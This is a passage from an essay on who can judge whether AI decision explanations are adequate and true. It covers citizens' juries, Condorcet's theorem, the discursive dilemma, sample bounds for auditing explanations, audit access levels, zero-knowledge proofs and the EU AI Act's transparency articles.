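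A smaller, more recent experiment had better results for groups. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered each one and explained why. Thirteen of its answers were right. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest worked in teams of four. The final answers of students who worked alone were 69% correct, about the same as the chatbot's. Teams that discussed the puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer reached 75%, and teams that saw the answer first reached 79%. Team members were also less likely to abandon a correct answer because the chatbot gave a wrong one. With so few teams, the teams' lead over the chatbot could be due to chance.

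This experiment also compares discussion with voting. Before anyone spoke, students wrote down an answer and how confident they were. In the teams that talked first, a vote weighted by confidence would have produced 38 errors. After discussion, but before seeing the chatbot's answer, the same teams made 32, so talking helped a little more than voting would have. The chatbot's advice then removed another 13 errors.

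The two experiments differ in two ways that matter for a panel. In the puzzle study, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, which may have protected them from adopting it. A puzzle also has a solution that one person can demonstrate to the others. One puzzle asked which of 11:22, 01:11, 15:51, 16:61 and 22:54 to discard. A student who notices that only 16:61 can't be a time on a digital clock can say so, and the rest can check. Nobody can demonstrate in this way that a defendant will reoffend. Judging an explanation can resemble either task. Someone with a second letter that contradicts the first can demonstrate that one of them is false, but a panel with a single plausible letter is more like the people in the chatroom.

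### Two juries on the value of an explanation

A panel may also have to decide how much explanation is worth having, which is partly a question of values. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the systems less accurate. A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public for several days to hear experts, discuss a policy question and vote. Each of these juries had 18 members and lasted five days (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

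The jurors considered four situations and chose one of three systems for each. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which facts mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Situation | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
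| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Nearly two thirds of the jurors had said beforehand that they were uncomfortable with automating more decisions without human intervention. Even so, large majorities chose the system that explained nothing for both medical uses. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis could kill and that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," a juror said about kidney transplants. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge the result.

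This is good evidence that members of the public can work through a difficult trade-off and distinguish between uses. It also means no single amount of explanation would have satisfied these juries for every use. But the jurors did not have to judge whether any explanation was true. The organisers told them what each system could explain and how accurate it was, and had chosen the accuracy figures to make the choices clear. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple, explainable model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case there is no trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

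The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. For the medical situations, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from any rejected applicants or defendants. The two juries mostly agreed, except on recruitment, where Manchester divided equally between the three systems while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. Both had heard the same evidence from the same witnesses, so a lender that consulted only one jury could have mistaken the views of that particular mix of people for the public's.

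*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal for citizens' assemblies on the use of personal data, says that high agreement is common in assemblies like these. It cites research finding that they deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate by framing the question. Those are reasons to trust them on questions of value. Their agreement is less of a reason to trust them on questions of fact, because group A in the Austrian study also agreed.

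Even when everyone votes sincerely, the winner can depend on how the votes are counted. In the criminal justice case, system A received the most votes, but 21 of the 36 jurors preferred something more accurate. If those who chose C preferred B to A, B would have beaten A by 21 votes to 15 in a head-to-head vote. B would probably also have beaten C by 28 to 8. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet recommended comparing options in pairs like this, in a book that also examined when a majority is likely to be right.

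### Condorcet's arithmetic

Suppose three judges must decide whether an explanation is faithful, and each has a 60% chance of being right, whatever the others think. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one judge. For an odd number of judges n, each right with probability p, the general formula is:

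P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing them from the panel. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if p is above one half and the judges err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls towards 0.

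| Judges | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Half the time, all follow one cue that is right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 2% |

The middle column assumes that judges share some of their errors, as people who read the same explanation often do. In half of cases they judge independently, and a panel of 101 is right in 98% of those cases. In the other half they all follow the same cue, such as a fluent style or a familiar chart, so the panel is no more accurate than a single judge, who is right 60% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy is 79%, and adding more judges could not raise it above 80%. If the judges always followed the cue, accuracy would stay at 60% however large the panel was. The program's prediction in the chatroom was a cue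 of this kind, although some groups ignored it.

The last column applies to the false letter about two years at one address. If six in ten applicants would believe it, each has a 40% chance of judging it correctly. A panel of three would approve the letter about two-thirds of the time, and a panel of 101 would almost always approve it. A company that consulted more people in good faith could therefore become more confident in a false explanation.

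Judges differ in ability, and nobody knows in advance how often they are right. The theorem allows for some variation, but it requires people to be better than chance at this particular question, and evidence of that is missing. They may well be good at predicting whether other readers will understand a letter but poor at detecting whether it is true. A larger panel would then be more reliable about whether readers will understand the letter, but less reliable about whether it is true.

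Condorcet's theorem also suggests how much accuracy a group can lose through discussion. Talking makes people's errors less independent, because a persuasive member can mislead everyone at once. In the extreme case, eleven judges end up with a single shared opinion. If each would have been right 60% of the time alone, that opinion has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat a vote without discussion. For 101 judges, it has to be right more than 98% of the time, which would be hard to achieve. But when each judge is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 without discussion is right 2% of the time, and almost any discussion would be an improvement. So discussion is most useful on questions that most people get wrong, provided that someone in the group has evidence to offer.

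A panel can keep some of both advantages by voting privately before and after discussion, as the Austrian participants did. If the vote changes, the panel can ask which argument changed it. Group B, for example, could have cited the weights.

### Three judges and three objections

Counting votes has another problem, even when every judge is careful and honest. Suppose a panel agrees that an explanation is sufficient if and only if it is faithful, understandable and relevant to what the applicant wants to do. Three judges read a refusal letter. The first suspects that the lender has changed its software since writing it. The second thinks that most applicants would not understand it. The third thinks the letter is faithful and understandable but recommends a change that no applicant could make.

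| | Faithful? | Understandable? | Relevant? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second judge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the letter is sufficient by the panel's definition, yet all three judges find it insufficient. The panel's judgments are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier noticed a similar problem in courts where several judges decide a case together.

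It is tempting to look for a cleverer way of counting. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that none exists if the method has to meet a few conditions that all seem reasonable. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, a compound of them (such as "both are true") and the negations of all these. The conditions on the method are:

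- It works for every combination of views that the members could hold without contradicting themselves.
- It gives every member's view equal weight, so swapping two members' votes never changes the result.
- The group's position on each statement depends only on the members' views of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The group's positions must also be complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). List and Pettit showed that no method can meet all of these requirements.

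The proof for the panel of three starts from the second and third conditions, which mean that only the number of votes for a statement can matter. Suppose two votes are enough for acceptance. In the table, the panel then accepts all three criteria and has to accept that the letter is sufficient. Nobody voted for that, so zero votes must also be enough. But if nobody thinks a letter is faithful, all three judges think it is not faithful. Since the panel accepts "faithful" on zero votes, it has to reject "not faithful" on three, so three votes must always mean rejection.

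That leads to a contradiction if all three judges agree that another letter is understandable and relevant but not faithful. "Understandable" and "relevant" fail with three votes each, while "sufficient" passes with none, so the panel calls the letter sufficient even though it has found that the letter fails two of the criteria.

If two votes are not enough to accept a statement, then whenever two judges affirm one, the panel has to accept its negation, which only one judge affirms. One vote must therefore be enough. If each judge thinks a letter meets just one criterion, and each chooses a different one, all three criteria pass with one vote each. "Sufficient" then has to pass with no votes, which leads to the same contradiction.

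### What a panel can give up

A panel that votes on each criterion and derives its verdict from the results gives up the third condition, because the verdict no longer depends on what members think it should be. The panel can then give the lender a consistent set of reasons, but it may approve a letter that every member would have rejected.

A panel that votes only on the verdict respects its members' conclusions but gives up completeness, because it takes no position on the criteria. In the example, it would unanimously reject the letter, but if the lender asked what to correct, the panel could not name any fault that a majority agreed on.

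Whether a group is more often right when it votes on each criterion or on the overall verdict depends on how well people judge each criterion. Suppose 101 judges are each right 70% of the time about each of the three criteria, independently, and a letter meets all three. A majority vote on each criterion will almost certainly approve the letter. But a judge who must be right about all three to call it sufficient will do so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a majority vote on the verdict will almost certainly reject it.

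The false letter about the address reverses the result. It is understandable and relevant, and judges are again right about each of those points 70% of the time. But it sounds so sensible that they are right about its faithfulness only 40% of the time. If the panel votes on each criterion, it approves the letter about 98% of the time. If it votes on the verdict, each judge approves the letter with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%, so the panel almost certainly rejects it. The panel is right partly by luck, since more than four in ten of the judges who reject the letter believe it is true and object to a fault it doesn't have.

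Voting on criteria is therefore the better method only where most people can judge each criterion. This is a strong objection to using it to judge faithfulness, because there is only poor evidence that readers can detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it.

A panel could instead accept a statement only when more than three quarters of its members affirm it. It could then never accept all three criteria and also accept that the letter is insufficient, because four groups that each contain more than three quarters of the panel must share at least one member, and that member would have to hold contradictory views. But the panel would often reach no position on a statement. In the example, it would agree that the letter is insufficient and leave all three criteria open.

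Discussion offers another way out of the dilemma, by relaxing the condition that the method must work for every combination of views. Suppose the judges still disagree after talking, but only about how strict to be. One rejects the letter on every criterion, another objects only to its relevance, and a third accepts it. The majority then finds the letter faithful and understandable but irrelevant, and therefore insufficient, which is consistent. A panel doesn't have to be unanimous to avoid the dilemma, but its members' disagreements do have to fall on a single scale, such as strictness. None of the group experiments tested whether discussion produces this pattern of disagreement.

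The remaining option is to stop giving everyone's judgment equal weight. The panel could leave faithfulness to someone who can test it, such as an auditor with access to the system, and vote only on whether the letter is understandable and relevant. It would then reject the false letter whenever the auditor detected the falsehood, even if all the applicants believed it. The applicants would have to accept the auditor's finding over their own unanimous impression, and they couldn't tell from the letter whether the auditor was right.

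## Can users or auditors check an explanation against the system?

An auditor who doubts the letter about two years at one address could check it against the lender's system, if the lender lets her, or against the decisions that other applicants received. Applicants have no access to the system, but they can pool their decisions and letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases such a group would need to tell how often a provider's explanations match its system.

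### A region and a rule

They treat a local explanation as a region of similar cases together with a simple rule that should match the system's decisions throughout that region. The lender's false letter could take this form. Suppose the lender rounds incomes to the nearest €10,000. The region is everyone who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments, and the rule accepts those who have lived at their address for at least two years. But the lender's formula accepts them only after four years.

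An explanation's local loss is the share of cases in its region where its rule incorrectly predicts the system's decision. If the region contains 500 of 10,000 applicants (5%), and the rule is wrong for the 100 of them who have lived at their address for at least two years but less than four, the local loss is 20%.

A lender could reduce the local loss to zero by shrinking the region until it contained only the applicant. The rule "refuse" would then be correct, but she would learn nothing from it. The original letter had no stated region, so the lender could dismiss any contradictory case by claiming that the letter was about her alone. But a region that contained everyone would need a rule as complicated as the system. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore leave the size open and measure locality, written λ, the smallest share of cases that any of the provider's regions covers.

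To judge a provider's explanations as a whole, the group picks a tolerated error γ, such as 10%. The explainability loss is the share of cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. Suppose one provider's explanations are each wrong on 5% of their region, while a second provider has one explanation in ten that is wrong on half its region and the rest are perfect. The average loss is 5% for both, but with γ at 10%, the explainability loss is 0 for the first provider and 10% for the second.

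Several popular methods fit this definition. Anchors describe a box of cases, such as everyone within certain ranges of income and age, in which the system nearly always gives the same answer. LIME and gradient-based methods both approximate the system near one case with a weighted sum. Gradients measure how fast the output changes with each input.

### Pooling cases

In this model, the group receives a random sample of cases, each with the system's decision and the provider's explanation. It cannot submit invented applications.

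Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a simple procedure works if the regions are large enough. The group splits its cases into two piles. It takes each explanation in one pile, finds the cases in the other pile that fall within its region, and counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. Each count is reliable only if there are enough of these comparison cases. When a region covers a share λ of all cases, finding k comparison cases takes about k/λ cases in total, so halving λ doubles the work. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of cases the group needs is at most proportional to

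1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₂ is the error the group will accept in its estimate of the explainability loss, and ε₁ is the leeway it allows around the threshold γ.

Combining rough estimates from many regions might reduce the number of cases needed, but one comparison case per region is not always enough to measure the explainability loss. For example, if each of one provider's explanations is wrong on 10% of its region, while half of another provider's are perfect and half are wrong on 20%, then with a tolerated error of 15% the explainability loss is 0 for the first provider and 50% for the second. A group with one comparison case per region would see the rule fail 10% of the time for both providers. Two cases per region would reveal the difference, because the rule would fail on both cases in 1% of the first provider's regions and 2% of the second's.

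Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct subtler pairs of possibilities, which stay indistinguishable until some region contains more cases, and the number required rises with the precision the group wants. They use these pairs to prove a lower bound on the number of cases an audit needs. For any auditing procedure and almost any population, some system and its explanations will make the group's estimate wrong at least a third of the time unless the group has on the order of 1/λ cases. The simple procedure also needs a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines how hard the audit is.

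### Nested spheres

To show how small regions can get, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine cases spread evenly over three hollow spheres, one inside another. The space has d dimensions, one for each input. The system accepts all cases on the inner and outer spheres and refuses all cases on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a rule that divides it with a straight cut.

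A straight cut cannot follow the curve of the spheres across a wide region. The spheres are almost flat in a small enough patch, but with many inputs such a patch contains very few cases. An explanation for any case on the outer sphere therefore either is wrong on at least 1/6 of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one case in 81 with five inputs, the fewest the proof allows, and one in 1.16 billion with 20. The outer sphere holds a third of all cases.

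The table compares a region of that size with one that covers 5% of cases. The last row uses the constants in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof and assumes that the estimate must be within 10 percentage points 95% of the time. It also assumes a tolerated error of 10%, but explanations that are wrong for 5% to 15% of the cases in their regions can be counted as either within or above that limit.

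| Cases the group must pool | Region covers 5% | Region covers one case in 1.16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| To find one comparison case, on average | 20 | 1.16 billion |
| To find 100 comparison cases, on average | 2,000 | 116 billion |
| To be sure of the estimate | about 760,000 | about 42 trillion |

Few groups could collect 760,000 cases, but 2,000 would be enough for a rough check of a region containing 5% of cases. That would give the group about 100 comparison cases in the region, enough to measure a local loss of 10% with a typical error of three percentage points.

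The spheres are less realistic than the table might suggest. To make the proof work, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place them extremely close together. With 20 inputs, the outer sphere is less than a millionth wider than the middle one, as if a lender changed its decision on a €40,000 income because of three cents. For evidence from practice, they offer an argument about images rather than a measurement. Explanations of image classifiers often highlight the pixels that mattered in one photograph, and they would hardly expect a rule based on those pixels to work for almost any other natural photograph. That is plausible, but it is little evidence about lenders that use 20 well-behaved inputs.

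### Is "never" justified?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that collectives of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". Their results don't support this for small systems, and they acknowledge that people can audit anchors on tables with few inputs. If 1,000 random applicants pooled their letters, about 50 would fall in the region in the loan example, and about ten of those would have been refused, contrary to the rule.

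The lower bound also describes a worst case. In its proof, the system's decisions vary at random between tiny subdivisions of each region, while the explanation is always "accept". Decisions in real systems are usually less random. The proof also requires λ to be smaller than ε₂², and ε₂ to be below 1/48, so it covers only providers with at least one region containing fewer than about one in 2,300 cases. For regions as small as those on the 20-dimensional sphere, with both tolerances at 0.01, the proof guarantees that some system can defeat a group with up to about 8 million cases. This is far below 1.16 billion, but a campaign group would still struggle to collect that many letters.

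Worst-case guarantees can require far more samples than are needed in practice. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that its guarantee for computing an explanation on a standard income dataset required about 100 billion samples, when about 1,000 were enough. This result is about producing explanations, not auditing them, so it does not show that audits could also use far fewer samples than their guarantees require.

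The smallest region may not deserve so much weight, since one eccentric applicant could make λ tiny. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise answer for anchors. Subject to some further conditions, the difficulty depends on how many cases one could pick so that none lies in another's region. One eccentric applicant adds at most one to that number, while thousands of small, separate regions make it very large. Bressan and colleagues regard this as support for the negative result, because one would expect many small regions with many inputs.

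Both of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds assume a random sample, which volunteers rarely provide. If only refused applicants send in their letters, the group will never see an acceptance that contradicts an explanation. But a campaign group could also benefit from choosing its sample, by seeking out people with nearly identical records. Their cases couldn't be used to estimate how often the lender's explanations are wrong, but two of them might be enough to show that one letter is false. Finding a suitable pair is easy with three inputs but much harder with 20. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow over a million possible profiles, and if all were equally common, a group of 10,000 applicants would have about a 1% chance of including anyone with the required profile.

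The framework does not cover explanations based on Shapley values, like the loan attributions, because it is unclear what region or rule they imply. This limits the theorems, but it doesn't make Shapley values easier to check. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if the set of systems consistent with it is less complex than the set consistent with the decision alone. By this definition, Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees in general, but become informative if the reader knows that the tree has only a few levels. Similarly, counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but become informative if there is a limit on how steeply the function can change.

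Suppose the lender discloses the applicant's score of 3 and guarantees that another year at the same address never adds more than 1 point. She can then work out that she needs at least three more years to reach 6, so the letter must be false. She can do this without other applicants or access to the system, but she must know that the guarantee is true.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude more cautiously that users without access to the model can never guarantee trust. This is right, partly for a reason unrelated to sample size. They consider a low explainability loss necessary for trusting a provider but not sufficient. A lender might refuse people born abroad but explain its decisions with a rule about time at the current address. If that rule happened to match every decision, users could pool every case and still find no error.

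### An auditor who asks the questions

The group's greatest handicap is having to wait for the right cases to turn up. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), by contrast, studies an auditor who can submit any input and receives a decision and an explanation each time. She wants to know whether the system is sensitive to a particular feature, such as nationality, meaning that two cases that differ only in nationality can get different decisions.

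Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of this kind. If 1% of all possible pairs get different decisions, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. But if she knows that the system is a weighted sum, and the provider truthfully gives her the nearest case with the opposite decision, that single counterfactual answers her question.

The loan formula shows why. The refused applicant needs 3 more points, and the shortest route to them changes each input in proportion to its weight:

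| Input | Weight | Change in the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | 2 | +0.43 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −0.64 |
| Years at address | 1 | +0.21 |

These changes add up to 3 points and are in the same ratio as the weights, 2 : −3 : 1. If nationality were also an input but had a weight of zero, nationality would not change. The auditor would then know that the formula ignores it, although address could still act as a proxy.

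The applicant in this counterfactual has 1.36 missed payments, which is impossible. A lender might sensibly prefer the counterfactual that removes one missed payment and changes nothing else. An auditor who applied the theorem to that letter would wrongly conclude that income and address don't matter. So one true explanation can be better than another for the applicant but worse for the auditor.

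Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing more from anchors than from the decisions alone. Typical anchors did much better in the experiments. On one set of income data, the auditor learned the system more accurately with less than half as many queries. With decision trees, the provider explains a decision by listing the tests that led to it. For a 1,030-node tree trained on credit data, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

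All these results assume an honest provider. If the lender gives true decisions but may lie about its reasons, the auditor can check the false letter with one query. She submits the same application with two years at the address, and the system refuses it. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often an anchor holds, she needs about 185 cases from its region, and the rarity of such cases among real applicants no longer matters. But she has to choose realistic cases, because an error rate measured on invented people who would never apply doesn't affect any real applicants.

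Estimating an anchor's error more precisely, to within one percentage point, takes about 18,400 cases, far more than the 300 pairs that would reveal sensitivity to nationality. *XAudit* therefore recommends ignoring the explanations if the provider is likely to lie. This is good advice for an inspector looking for discrimination, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know whether her letter is true.

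Queries also fail if the lender answers them with a different system from the one that decides real applications. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries instead. They also note that a provider can't safely lie about decisions if the auditor already knows some of the true ones. Applicants can supply those, so a group that could never estimate the explainability loss could still help an auditor. If the two systems gave different decisions for about 5% of applicants, an auditor who resubmitted 100 randomly chosen applications would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

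### How much access an auditor needs

Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from several kinds of access that reveal more. The table adds the applicants' pooled cases, which give them less than black-box access.

| Access | What it allows | What an auditor of the lender could do |
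|---|---|---|
| Pooled cases | Reading decisions and explanations that others received | Compare letters |
| Black-box | Submitting any input and seeing the output | Test an invented applicant |
| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information, such as probabilities | See how close a refusal was |
| De facto white-box | Running any analysis without copying the model | Search a neural network for traces of nationality |
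| White-box | Full access to the model, including its internal values | Take a copy and analyse it independently |
| Outside-the-box | Reading code, data, documents and internal test results | Discover that policy sets a penalty of 1 where the software uses 3 |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, since nobody can try every input. In their example, an auditor could test a chatbot in thousands of conversations and still miss the ones in which it flatters users' political views. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of the user's politics would be stronger evidence that the chatbot cannot adapt to them. An auditor could look for nationality in a lender's neural network in the same way. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and still under development, so a failure to find nationality might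 only mean that the auditor used the wrong tool.

They also consider explanations from black-box methods unreliable, because these often fail to identify which inputs caused an output. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients directly, but this helps less than it seems to, since Günther and colleagues prove that even an exact gradient is uninformative about smooth functions in general. An auditor with access to a model gains more from examining a whole region of inputs than from producing a better explanation of one case.

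*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than their title suggests. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the provider lets the auditor query the system it has deployed.

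Even full access to the model may not be enough. Bressan and colleagues prove that in some cases no amount of random data is certain to reveal how often anchors hold, even though the auditor knows exactly how the system decides. She also needs to know who applies. She can tell from the loan formula that the false rule fails for people who have lived at their address for two or three years, but not how many such people apply. For that, she needs the lender's records, which count as outside-the-box access.

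Providers object that an auditor might leak the model. A competitor could then copy it, and criminals could misuse some kinds of system. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect stiff resistance to any requirement to publish valuable models. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors, for example, work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. An AI provider could let auditors run their analyses on its own servers, or let them develop tests on a mock model and then run those tests on the real one. It could also host auditors on its premises, as nuclear facilities do with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

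These are reasonable answers to an honest worry about leaks, but they don't remove a provider's other motive for secrecy, which is that a refused applicant could use a true explanation to challenge the decision. A lender benefits from giving reasons that nobody can contest, which is easier when nobody can examine the model.

### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography can be used to check some of a provider's claims while the model stays secret. In *ExpProof*, a system by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), the bank has to prove that it calculated each explanation properly. They reject making customers compare their explanations. They call it lopsided to put the whole burden on the customer, and they think no individual could collect enough cases.

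The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's internal values. The code reveals nothing about these values, but it no longer matches if the bank changes them. For each application, the bank then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it applied an agreed version of LIME to the committed model. The recipient can verify this without seeing the private information behind the proof.

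LIME generates several hundred artificial cases similar to the applicant's, obtains the model's decision for each, and finds a weighted sum of the inputs that roughly reproduces those decisions. It reports the inputs with the largest weights. A dishonest bank could choose the artificial cases so that a suspicious input seemed harmless. *ExpProof* prevents this by having the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, which the software uses to generate the cases. The proof also covers the model's decisions on these cases and the calculation of the weights.

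In tests on data with 14 to 23 inputs, the bank's computer took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for standard LIME, and the customer's took about 0.12 seconds to check it. Producing a proof took nearly five minutes for a variant that looks for the nearest change of decision before applying LIME. These times are practical for a loan application, but the models tested were neural networks with only two layers of 16 units each and combinations of five or six decision trees. The tests provide no evidence of how long this would take for a large language model.

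A customer can check such a proof without understanding the model, trusting the bank or consulting other applicants. But she learns only that the bank followed the agreed method. If LIME describes the model poorly near her case, the explanation will be poor and still pass the check. The lender could not produce such a proof for its false letter, because somebody wrote the letter instead of calculating it with LIME. However, the lender could train a model that discriminates while producing harmless-looking LIME explanations, and these would pass the check in *ExpProof*.

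Yadav, Laufer and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of how the provider trained the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers research on such proofs, and on proofs of test results and individual outputs. A proof of training shows that the provider followed a stated procedure, but someone still has to judge whether that procedure was acceptable.

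If providers also had to certify that an explanation holds throughout a stated region of inputs, as Günther and colleagues suggest, the lender would have to say which applicants its rule about two years at one address holds for. An auditor with black-box access could then test the rule on invented applicants from that group. The lender has little reason to provide this statement unless it is required to, and applicants can't force it to, even as a group.

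## What do laws and standards require, and who decides whether it has been met?

A legislature can force a lender to explain its decisions, which applicants cannot do even as a group. Legislators then have to say how much explanation is enough, usually with a phrase such as "sufficiently transparent" or "meaningful information". The company is the first to judge whether its own explanation meets that standard. If someone complains, a public authority or a court judges the explanation again, and it can demand evidence that applicants cannot get.

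### Two articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, though many of its provisions apply later. Much of it concerns "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The lender's scoring system would therefore be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 13* covers what the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This defines sufficiency by what the deployer must be able to do. The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements, and, when appropriate, its performance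 for particular groups of people. A lender might learn from them, for instance, that the score is less accurate for recent immigrants.

The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require every system to produce explanations. A provider could argue that good documentation is enough for a loan officer to properly use a score that comes without an explanation. The article also gives the refused applicant no rights.

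The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out her right. It covers people subject to a deployer's decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The lender might satisfy this wording by telling her, "The score counted heavily, and your missed payments were the main reason for it." The article does not mention what she could change or how she could check what the lender tells her. If the lender bought the system and has only the provider's instructions, it may not know much more itself.

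Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a similar right for decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read that right broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score from another company is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 therefore matters most when a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence.

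### When the rules apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment published nine days earlier postponed many of them. This was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Lender or credit agency to applicant | Already applies |
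| AI Act, Article 86 | Lender to applicant | 2 August 2026, on its wording |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to lender | 2 December 2027 |

For high-risk systems that are products or safety components of products, Article 13 applies from 2 August 2028.

The date on which Article 86 starts to apply is open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 13 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but it did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. A lender could still argue that nobody can have rights against the deployer of a high-risk system before the classification rules apply. It could also cite the transitional provisions, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. For high-risk systems already in service when the Chapter III rules start, these provisions apply the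 Act only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. Both readings are reasonable, so the applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR wherever she can.

Under the same transitional provision, a private lender could keep an old scoring system outside Article 13 for years by not changing its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

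Harmonised standards are supposed to make phrases like "sufficiently transparent" more precise. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are late, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the delays among the reasons for the postponement. The Commission also has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

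Without a standard, a provider has to decide for itself what the vague term "sufficiently" means. For credit scoring, the Act also lets the provider assess its own compliance before it sells the system. National market surveillance authorities can check afterwards, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries had not appointed theirs a year after the deadline. In those countries, there is not yet an authority to overrule the provider's interpretation.

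### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR sets an equally vague criterion by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to apply this phrase to a real refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

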